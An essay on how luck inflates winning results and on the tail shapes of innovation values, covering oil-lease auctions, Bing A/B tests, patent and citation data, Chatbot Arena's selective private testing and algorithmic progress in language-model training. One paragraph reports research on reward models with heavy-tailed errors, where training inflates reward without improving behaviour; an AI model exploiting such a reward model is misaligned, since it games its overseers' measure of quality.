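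The companies' complete lists of findings would be more useful than one pair. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many turn up in a second catch, and the same method works here. If one laboratory had found ten weaknesses and the other eight, with four in common, the second would have found 40% of the first one's list. If it had also found 40% of all the weaknesses that exist, there would be 20 in total, 14 known and six unknown. But laboratories with similar methods overlap more than independent ones would, so this estimate would probably be too low.

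### Does crowding extend to the largest discoveries?

Scientists look hardest for discoveries they expect to matter. Hill and Stein predicted each protein structure's citations using only information available before work on it began. They found that the proteins with the highest predictions attracted many more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years on average, compared with 17 for the rest.

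This resembles a finite pool in which searchers tend to find the large discoveries first. When people can recognize an important problem in advance, it will probably not stay unsolved for long, and whoever solves it will often have a rival close behind. In Clancy's example, someone else has a 10% chance each year of making an important discovery, so the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years is only 12%.

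The argument doesn't apply to discoveries whose importance is clear only afterwards, or that require unusual training. These may have a λ close to zero however large they are, so they would hardly ever appear in a list of multiples. For example, many mathematicians were refining one approach to matrix multiplication, but their number didn't indicate that a different approach would lower the exponent much further.

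The Cold War separated two groups of able mathematicians for decades, and they developed some different subfields instead of simply duplicating each other's work. Clancy cites a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran describing subfields that flourished in Moscow around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold but received much less attention in the United States. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

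## How much of a winning result is luck in the measurement?

Researchers often have to choose between candidates using a single noisy measurement of each. If they take the highest score out of many, they tend to pick a candidate whose measurement was lucky, so the best result of a large search looks better than it is. This is called the winner's curse. A second team making the same discovery independently would confirm the result, but most discoveries have only one discoverer.

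### Oil leases and jars of coins

The name "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Atlantic Richfield once won every tract it bid on at a lease sale and was short of money for a couple of years afterwards. The company wanted to avoid a repeat, and in 1971 three of its engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published a paper explaining what goes wrong.

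Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their estimates of how much oil it contains are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most, so the winner tends to be the one that overestimated the most. The overestimate also grows with the number of bidders. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) recounts that engineers said a bidder should feel "Ill" after winning "against 50 others".

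In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. The top two bidders on each tract were bidding for the same oil, so these leads came from differences in their guesses and bidding strategies, even though a large lead usually suggests that the best result is much better than the next.

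Bazerman and Samuelson reproduced the winner's curse in 48 classroom auctions of jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was too low, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

It is less clear how badly experienced companies suffer from the curse. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969, in which 62% were dry and the average lease lost money. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about prices and interest rates and found that the same lease sales were profitable overall. Even so, they calculated that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by cutting all their bids by a fixed percentage. For Texaco, the best cut was 85%.

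### Choosing between estimates

Oil companies at an auction all estimate the value of the same tract, whereas researchers choose between candidates that really differ. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the highest estimate is still too high on average, even if every estimate is right on average.

Smith and Winkler's example has three options, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one unit apart, the average excess is 0.54, and if they are three units apart, it is 0.07. The last two figures come from *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007), which Smith and Winkler published after a reader noticed that their simulation had understated the problem. With 30 equally good options, the excess is about two standard deviations,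 according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. So luck matters most when there are many nearly equal options.

If all the measurements are equally noisy and the noise is normal, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, but it won't be as good as its score. When some measurements are noisier than others, a high score from a noisier measurement should count for less, and the best choice may be a different candidate.

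In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls independently developing this analysis in a paper that overlapped heavily with Smith and Winkler's and came out a year later.

### A thousand candidates and one noisy test

Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a true quality q, drawn from a standard normal distribution. A test adds an independent error e, also standard normal, so the measured score is

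m = q + e.

The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The expected best of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, so the best score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

Since q and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of a given score on average. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is luck. The best candidate's true quality averages 3.2, so the test usually fails to identify that candidate.

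If r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, a candidate with score m has an expected quality of r·m. The winner's expected quality is √r times the expected best under exact measurement. Correlation between researchers reduces the best draw by a factor of the same form, √(1 − ρ), so noise can also be expressed as a loss of draws. With r = 0.5, choosing from 1,000 noisy results is about as good as choosing from 56 exact ones.

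A second test of the leading candidates recovers part of the loss.

| Method of choosing | Extra tests | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first score | 0 | 2.3 |
| Retest the top ten, take the highest average | 10 | 2.6 |
| Retest all 1,000, take the highest average | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| Retest the top ten without error, take the best | 10 exact tests | 3.0 |
| Know every true quality | | 3.2 |

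Retesting ten candidates is almost as good as retesting all of them, because the other 990 seldom include one that would win. The winner's average score over the two tests is about 3.9, though its expected quality is 2.6. The second score is also too high on average because it helped determine the winner, so an unbiased estimate would require a third test.

### Is the quality or the noise heavier-tailed?

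For other distributions of quality, the expected luck in a score follows from Tweedie's formula, which Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, trace to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, and f is the probability density of the measured scores, then a candidate with score m has an expected quality of

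m + s² × (slope of ln f at m).

In the upper tail, the slope of f is negative, so the expected quality is below the score. A score of 4 can come from a candidate of quality 3 with good luck or from one of quality 5 with bad luck. If candidates of quality 3 are much more common, good luck is the more likely explanation. The faster f falls in the tail, the more luck contributes to a high score.

| True quality | Expected luck in a high score m, if s = 1 | Best score of 1,000, on average | Luck in it |
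|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | m/2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 3/m | 56 | 0.08 |

With a Pareto tail, then, the top score is almost entirely real, and the luck in it shrinks as the score rises.

Swapping the last row's distributions makes quality normal and gives the noise the Pareto tail. The best score is still about 56, but only 0.08 of it is quality, so the winner is hardly better than a candidate picked at random. A larger search lowers the winner's expected quality further, to about 0.003 with a million candidates. The most promising candidates are then those with good but not extreme scores.

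When the distribution of quality or luck has a power-law tail, the top score comes almost entirely from whichever of the two tails falls more slowly. If both tails are power laws, that is the one with the smaller exponent. If the exponents are equal, a very high score is either nearly all quality or nearly all luck, and the relative sizes of the two tails determine the probability of each.

AI developers face this risk when they train a model to score well with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Kwa and colleagues that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, training can push the reward arbitrarily high while barely changing the trained model's behaviour. They then measured two reward models and found light tails, so the danger may be rare in practice.

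### Fourteen hundred experiments at a search engine

Microsoft is one of the few organizations with enough experiments to separate the two tails in its own data, because engineers at its search engine, Bing, test proposed changes on random groups of users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed 1,466 of these tests, which averaged about 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

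Most of the measured effects were tiny. Their standard deviation was 0.063%, and the middle half of them spanned only 0.036%, compared with about 0.085% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The largest gain was 1.5%. These figures suggest a heavy tail, but they include noise.

Azevedo and colleagues could separate true effects from measurement error because they knew how the error was distributed. Each test had millions of users, so the error was very close to normal, and its size could be estimated from the data. They assumed that the true effects follow a Student t-distribution, which has power-law tails, and chose the centre, width and exponent that made the measured results most likely. The estimated exponent was 1.15, compared with about 1.31 in their 2019 paper, and either value implies an infinite variance. Three other short-term measures gave exponents between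 0.8 and 1.3, while two measures of long-term use gave about 4.

Broken experiments can also produce outliers. If a fault makes one version of a page load more slowly, for example, the test will show a large false effect. Azevedo and colleagues therefore discarded tests with any sign of such problems, but a few undetected faults could still make the tail look heavier than it is. The researchers also warn against applying their exponent to other products.

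A tail this heavy changes how a company should use its test users. Suppose each test has n users, so that its noise is proportional to 1/√n, and the company adopts only ideas that score far above the noise. It then catches nearly all ideas whose true effect exceeds some multiple of 1/√n. If c is that threshold, the expected gain per idea is proportional to

∫ x · x^(−α−1) dx from c to infinity, which is proportional to c^(−(α−1)),

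and therefore to n^((α−1)/2). If α is above 3, the power of n is greater than 1, so doubling the size of a small test more than doubles its value, and a few precise tests are best. If α is below 3, each additional user adds less than the one before, and it is better to run many small tests.

At α = 1.15, doubling the users in a test increases its expected value by only about 5%. Splitting the original users among twice as many ideas increases the total expected value by about 90%, because most of the value lies in a few ideas whose effects are so large that even a crude test detects them. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes the researchers' finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. With a thin tail, a crude test seldom gives a result strong enough to change anyone's mind.

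This rule of thumb applies to small tests, but the full model leads to the same conclusion for Bing's large ones. A test with one million users would have given 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by 18%, if the extra ideas were as good as the rest.

### The best of 27 private models

AI companies choose between versions of a model in much the same way. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous models and ranks models by the users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

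Singh and colleagues measured the noise by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

Real versions differ, so choosing between them also brings real gains. If their true scores vary as much as the noise does, the best of 27 will score about 30 points above the average version, and half of that will be real. How much companies gained in practice is unclear. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the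 experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgement.

In principle, readers can allow for selection if they know how many versions a company tried. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, study an evaluator who sees only the best of k results, all of which measure the same effect, and who knows k. Whether the selection does harm depends on the noise:

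- If it is normal, the evaluator learns more from the best of k than from a random result, because the best varies less.
- If it follows a Gumbel distribution, selection only shifts the result by ln k, so the evaluator can subtract the shift and loses nothing.
- If it is exponential, the evaluator learns less, because the most informative results are those too low to occur if the treatment works, and selection tends to hide them.

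Arena's readers didn't know k, so they could not make any such allowance.

Noise also affects searches in which an agent keeps every change that improves the score. Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different results if they start from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the expected score by more than two standard deviations of this noise, it will keep about 16. Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in 700 attempts, so the count alone would be weak evidence that they were real. Their combined 11% cut in training time is more convincing, because luck in separate measurements would not add up to a faster run.

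Estimates of tail shape can be flukes too. Zhou gave a language model 2,000 prompts, with and without a disturbance to its inputs, and scored how toxic the responses were. The disturbance seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 results above the threshold in each group.

The toxicity scores of four language models also seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, although no score could exceed 1. When Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0. Taking logarithms turns any power law into an exponential tail, so this drop doesn't prove that the original heavy tails were an illusion. The heavy-tailed model's poor fit to the original scores for three of the four language models is better evidence.

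### What the corrections cost

The simplest correction is to test the winner again and report only the new score. This takes one more test, or several if the noise is large. A public contest in training speed uses repeated runs and significance tests for this reason. But the new test must use new questions if developers have tuned their models to the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A second round on the same leaderboard would confirm such a gain without showing that the model was better in general.

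Another option is shrinkage, which lowers each score to the quality that past experience suggests. It requires no new tests, only the results of many earlier ones, including failures, and an accurate idea of the tail. The next table uses the 2019 estimates by Azevedo and colleagues for a typical Bing test, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.022%. The last column assumes a normal distribution with roughly the same variance as the Bing data.

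| Measured gain | Expected true gain, heavy tail | Expected true gain, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.06% |

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a gain of 0.054% is mostly luck even though it is statistically significant, while a gain of 0.15% is almost all real. An analyst who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would credit too much of the small gain as real and attribute more than half of the large one to luck.

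Coey and Cunningham avoid choosing a tail. They split the users of each past experiment into two random halves and use the result in one half to predict the result in the other. The two halves share the true effect but not the luck, so the prediction shows how much to shrink a measured result. However, each half has 41% more noise than the whole, and the method still needs many experiments.

Researchers who want a range for the winner's true quality can use wider confidence intervals. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the ordinary 95% interval around the best score runs from about 2.6 to 6.5 and contains the winner's true quality only about a third of the time. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 intervals contain their candidates' true quality, each has to extend 4.06 standard deviations either way instead of 1.96. The winner's interval then runs from 0.5 to 8.6. This method needs no assumption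 about how quality varies between candidates, but the interval is too wide to show whether the winner is exceptional or only slightly better than average.

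## Which tail shape do measured innovations follow?

Correcting a measured gain for luck, or forecasting the next record, requires knowing the tail shape of the results. Economists have tried to estimate it for patents, drugs and start-ups, and other researchers have tried for scientific papers. Many of the estimates use a method that the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975.

### Estimating a tail

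If results have a Pareto tail with exponent α, the logarithm of the ratio between a result above some threshold and the threshold itself is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator averages these logarithms to estimate the tail index ξ, which equals 1/α.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six largest improvements in a field are 35, 20, 15, 12, 11 and 10. The threshold is 10, and dividing the other five by it gives 3.5, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. Their natural logarithms are 1.25, 0.69, 0.41, 0.18 and 0.10, which average about 0.53. That average is the estimate of ξ, and its reciprocal, about 1.9, is the estimate of α.

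With k results above the threshold, the standard error of α is roughly α/√k, or 0.85 here. If the largest improvement had been 70 instead of 35, the estimate would have been 1.5. When α = 2, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 results above the threshold.

The choice of threshold is a further source of error. A high threshold leaves few results, and a low one lets in ordinary results that don't belong to the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and found none that was best for every distribution. They applied many of them to summer rainfall in Padua. With the same model fitted by the same method, the chosen thresholds left between 34 and 663 rainy days, and the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, equivalent to α of about 14 and 4.

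Analysts often try several thresholds and look for a range where the estimate hardly changes, but this can mislead too. *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (2019) gives the example of the log-gamma distribution, for which the Hill estimate looks stable until about 500 results are included but is far from the true value.

The Hill estimator also can't show that a tail is thin. It averages positive numbers, so it would produce a value of α even for adult heights, which have a thin tail. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) therefore recommend testing whether the power law fits at all, then comparing its likelihood with that of alternatives such as the lognormal. Even then, they write, one can rarely be certain that a quantity follows a power law. They are harsher about the older practice of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic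 axes, which gave values between 0.2 and 0.5 on artificial data with α = 1.5.

### Lognormal or Pareto?

On logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line, while a lognormal tail bends downward so gradually that a short stretch of it looks straight.

Suppose a field has made 1,000 draws from a standard lognormal, and an analyst who doesn't know this applies the Hill estimator to the top 100. The estimate of α will be about 2.1. The next table extends the true distribution and the fitted one to 100,000 draws.

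| | Lognormal | Fitted Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds | 22 | 32 |
| Level that one draw in 100,000 exceeds | 71 | 282 |
| Average overshoot of a record at the second level | 27% | 90% |

After 1,000 draws, the data can't show which tail shape is right. The best of 1,000 lognormal draws lies between about 16 and 49 nine times in ten, and that range includes both 22 and 32. But the two forecasts for 100,000 draws differ by a factor of four, and the predicted sizes of the next improvement also differ greatly.

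A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs roughly 270 results from the top tenth of draws to detect the bend 80% of the time, which means roughly 2,700 draws in total. If the analyst trusts only the top 1% to represent the tail, the test needs about 720 results, or 72,000 draws. These numbers are the same for a lognormal of any width, because changing the width only stretches the logarithmic scale.

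### What inventions earn

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared several collections of inventions and young companies. For the patents in the first two rows, they used surveys and interviews to value each invention. They estimated α by fitting a line to the number of cases above each value. This version of the straight-line method did much better than the histogram in Clauset and colleagues' test.

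| Sample | Number | Share of value in the top tenth | α in roughly the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences of six universities, by year | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups with venture capital, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
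| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an α above 1. If the other tails were Pareto, their averages would be infinite, and buying more patents would not make an investor's returns predictable. But the plots of individual inventions all bent downward, and the lognormal fitted most of the samples best overall. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, had also found that the lognormal fitted the German patent data better than the Pareto or Singh–Maddala distributions.

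Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, accept that the distributions look lognormal as a whole but argue that the tail falls off more slowly than a lognormal's. They applied the Hill estimator, with thresholds chosen from the data, to patent citations and the Harvard licences, and a related method to Dutch and British surveys of patent values. They estimated α at about 0.7 for the financial measures and 3 to 5 for the citations.

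Neither side has enough data to settle which tail shape is correct. The Harvard sample has 118 licences in total, fewer than half the number of tail results that the test above requires. But the gap between exponents of 0.7 and 3–5 is too wide for small samples to explain. Money and citations evidently measure different things, so innovation has no single tail exponent.

The stock market provides far more data. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, valued 1.8 million American patents granted between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, they subtracted the market's return from the owner's stock return over the three days from the grant, and estimated how much of the difference was due to the patent. They multiplied that amount by the company's market value, then scaled the result up because investors had already expected most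 grants.

The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, and one in a hundred was worth more than $121 million. The published percentiles imply an α of 1.0 between the top quarter and the top tenth, 1.3 between the top tenth and the top 5%, and 1.4 between the top 5% and the top 1%. A Pareto tail would keep α constant, and a lognormal that matched the first two values of α would reach 1.6 in the last range, so the measured tail falls between a Pareto and a lognormal.

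### Citations of papers

Papers are even more numerous, but citation habits vary between fields. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that a paper with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. When they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for 14 fields nearly coincided. All were close to a lognormal distribution, with a variance of 1.3 in the logarithm of the scaled citations.

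*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the test on 184 fields and about 750,000 papers. Across all fields together, a tenth of the papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If the curves were identical, the share of papers above that threshold would have fallen outside the range of 9% to 11% in about 13 fields by chance, but it did so in 55. Many of the 55 were engineering and social science fields with few citations per paper. Radicchi and colleagues had left out uncited papers. When Waltman and colleagues did the same, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, against 14 expected.

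These tests concern the top tenth and provide little evidence about the extremes. The most-cited papers in Radicchi and colleagues' data allow a rough check. The most-cited mathematics paper of 1999 had 32 times the field's average citations, and the fitted lognormal predicts that one of the 8,440 papers in the sample would exceed about 34 times the average. Across the 14 fields, the most-cited paper had between 0.5 and 1.4 times the citations predicted this way, so the lognormal doesn't systematically underestimate the top.

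Larger collections may have a different tail. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) also reports a lognormal for most papers, but finds that the most-cited ones follow a power law with an α of about 1.8. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) describes real citation distributions as often lying between a lognormal and a power law. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) finds that a lognormal fits better than a power law in a likelihood comparison, but the comparison covers the number of connections that inventors and organizations have, not the size of their inventions.

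### Value is not technical size

A patent's value depends on the size of its market as well as on the technical step it protects. Suppose value is the technical step T multiplied by a market factor M, the two are independent, and M has a Pareto tail with exponent α. For a step of size t, the value exceeds x only if M exceeds x/t, which for large x is t^α times as likely as M exceeding x. Averaging over all steps gives

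P(TM > x) ≈ E[T^α] · P(M > x),

as long as T has a thinner tail than M. The value then has the market's exponent, whatever the shape of T. If α = 1, the only thing about technical steps that affects the tail of value is their average size. Steps with a strict upper limit would produce the same tail as exponential steps with the same average.

An α near 1 is realistic for markets. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) finds exponents near 1 for company sizes, although here too the lognormal often fits better when the analysis includes only larger firms.

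The stock market data fit this explanation. In dollars, a patent at the 99th percentile is worth 38 times as much as the median patent. As a share of the company's value, the estimated effect at the 99th percentile is only four times the median. In a regression that already included citations, technology and year, adding company size raised the explained variation in patent values from 21% to 71%. However, Kogan and colleagues assumed that the share follows the upper half of a normal distribution, so their main method was unlikely to find a heavy tail in it. Their estimates using heavy-tailed distributions had a correlation of 84–89% with the original ones, but this doesn't show the shape of the tail.

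Value can have a heavy-looking tail even if no single factor does. Suppose 100 independent events, such as a test result or a competitor's delay, are each equally likely to raise an invention's value by 20% or lower it by a sixth. Their effects multiply, so the logarithms of those effects add. By the central limit theorem, the sum is roughly normal, which makes the value roughly lognormal. About one invention in a thousand ends up worth more than 300 times its starting value.

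Scherer and colleagues simulated this process for 100 companies. Each company's value changed every month by a normally distributed percentage, with an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 18.6%. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value, and the top quarter had an α of 1.00. Anyone who saw only the final values could easily have concluded that they came from a Pareto distribution.

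Multiplying only a few random factors does not produce values as unequal as those measured. When Scherer and colleagues multiplied three bounded random factors, for technical success, reaching the market and making a profit, the top tenth held only 24% of the value and α was 4.33. They then built a more detailed simulation with competitors, imitation and obsolescence. When the sizes of potential markets were spread evenly over a limited range, α for the most profitable quarter was between 2.8 and 4.2. When market sizes were taken from American industries and the number of competitors didn't depend on market size, α fell to between 1.1 and 2.2. Only the lower end of that range resembles the drug data, and no version was as unequal as the patents.

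Imitation has the opposite effect. When larger markets attracted more competitors in the simulation, the largest profits shrank and α rose to between 1.5 and 2.7. A company may therefore earn much less from a very large technical advance than the advance is worth to everyone else, or earn a lot from a small one if the patent keeps competitors out.

A survey of European patents by Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen (2011) suggests that inventors have little control over how valuable their patents are. Doubling the working time spent on an invention went with an increase of only about 3% in the patent's value. The researchers attribute this to demand and complementary inventions, which the company can't control.

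Citations lead to more citations, because researchers find papers through other papers' references. *Empirical Patterns in Google Scholar Citation Counts* (2014) suggests that the worth of papers may have a thin tail while citations grow exponentially with worth. Inventions that nobody uses can also be highly cited. IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet, and later let the patent lapse. The patent received 21 citations, which puts it in the top fifth of patents from its year.

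Most of these collections also leave out failures. The German survey covered only patents whose owners had paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep them for the full term. Leaving out failures doesn't change the exponent α of a Pareto tail, since everything above the threshold is still there. But without them, nobody knows how many attempts the successes took, so nobody can predict how many more the next record will need, even with a perfect estimate of α.

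### Which technical tails remain possible?

If technical steps and markets are independent, the steps can't have a heavier tail than the values. The lowest exponents for value are about 0.4 to 0.7, so this rules out only steps with even heavier tails than those exponents imply. Bounded, exponential, lognormal and most Pareto tails remain possible. The limit doesn't hold if larger steps attract more imitators.

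More direct measurements give different values of α. The productivity data that Kortum used suggest an α above 10, but they average over whole industries. Azevedo and colleagues estimated an α of 1.15 from the effects of individual changes to Bing, but that is a single product.

The evidence on value supports the conclusion that a small share of inventions will bring in most of the money. An investor can rely on that without knowing whether the tail is lognormal or Pareto. Judging whether the largest technical improvements are running out does require knowing the tail shape, because the average overshoot in the table of forecasts above was 27% for one shape and 90% for the other.

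To tell the candidate tail shapes apart, researchers would need to measure the same technical quantity in every one of thousands of attempts, including the failures. Plant breeders could have collected such data a century ago. In Barbados, random crossing took 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety, so the yields of the seedlings grown to find one variety might have been enough to tell a lognormal from a Pareto.

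## What do the recorded improvements in AI training look like?

Developers of language models are closer to having such data than most inventors are. They can train one model with an old method and another with a new one, then compare how much computing each needs to reach the same quality. Researchers have done this for the main advances of the past decade, and contestants in a public competition have done it for nearly a hundred smaller ones.

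### Two large changes and many small ones

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000. That estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of published models in 2024. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind it. They took a small modern model, swapped its components for older counterparts, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same loss. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.)

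Most of the changes improved training by less than a factor of 2. Better normalization and a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) helped most. Newer learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM networks to Transformers, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. In doublings, that is 3.0 instead of 4.4. So the size of a draw depends on which changes the model already includes.

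Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a factor of 100 this way, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. They found most of the rest by varying the size of the training run.

### When a gain has no single size

LSTM networks read text one word at a time. Transformers, which underlie today's language models, can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of small sizes, with up to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and fitted a curve to the best loss that each kind achieved with C arithmetic operations:

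Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. To reach the same loss as a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large when C increases tenfold.

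In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77x. For the much larger runs of 2023, the researchers estimate 352x for the early Transformer.

The other change that depends on scale is Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text. The 2020 rule favoured larger models too strongly, and correcting it contributed another 3.7x at 2023 budgets. The remaining changes together contribute about 2.6x, which brings the total to 3,360x. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%.

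The 3,360x figure is extrapolated to runs tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs. But in every variant Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress.

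The same invention can be worth a factor of 8 in a student's experiment and several hundred at a large company, but the draw model gives each improvement one size. Any list of measured improvements therefore describes one budget. When the budget grows, some improvements become larger and others stay the same, so the distribution widens as it did for sugarcane breeders, but without anyone needing a new idea.

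The ranking of ideas can also change with scale. Suppose change A reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.5 at every scale, while change B reduces it by a factor of (C/10^19)^0.15, where C is the number of training operations. At 10^18 operations, B's factor is 0.71, so training takes about 40% more compute. At 10^22 operations, B's factor is 2.8, nearly twice A's. Researchers who test ideas only on small models would keep A and discard B. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that ideas like B may exist, but don't identify one.

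Even the rate of progress depends on which model is the baseline. Many recent Transformers contain several specialized subnetworks and use only some of them for each word, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2 at any scale. If developers keep training larger models of this kind, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays the same.

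### A race with a public logbook

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best source for a long series of smaller improvements at one scale. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenged contestants to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model reached that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. They start from the current record holder's code and must show with repeated runs that their version reaches the target, unless their changes affect only how efficiently the code runs.

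*Modded-NanoGPT* gives dates and times for the first 41 records, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every later time up to October 2026. The next table groups the 92 steps after the baseline. It leaves out two occasions when the organizers retimed an existing record.

| Records | Period | Doublings of speed | Average cut in time per record | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
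| 2–21 | June 2024 to January 2025 | 3.94 | 13% | 32% |
| 22–41 | May to October 2025 | 0.36 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 42–62 | to January 2026 | 0.50 | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 63–77 | to March 2026 | 0.21 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 78–91 | after March 2026 | 0.35 | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| 92 | by October 2026 | 0.76 | 41% | 41% |
| 93 | October 2026 | 2.57 | 83% | 83% |

Contestants set 19 records in the four months to late January 2025, none in the next four months, and then 41 in eight months. Each entry builds on the previous one, so any further gain sets a record. The record rate therefore doesn't follow the 1/n rule for i.i.d. draws, under which 93 records would take about 10^40 attempts on average.

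The sizes are more surprising. After the first 21 records, the steps became much smaller, but then they stopped shrinking. Between records 22 and 91 the training time fell by a factor of 2.7, and the average cut stayed between about 1% and 2% throughout. An exponential distribution of logarithmic step sizes fits these 70 steps well. It predicts 17 cuts of at least 2% and eight of at least 3%, and there were 16 and seven. It also predicts that the largest would be about 6.6%, when it was 8.1%. (Seventy steps are too few to rule out a lognormal.)

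The next two records were much larger than this fit predicted. Under the fitted exponential, the chance that a given step is as large as record 92 is less than one in 10^16, and record 93 is more than three times as large as record 92, measured in logarithms.

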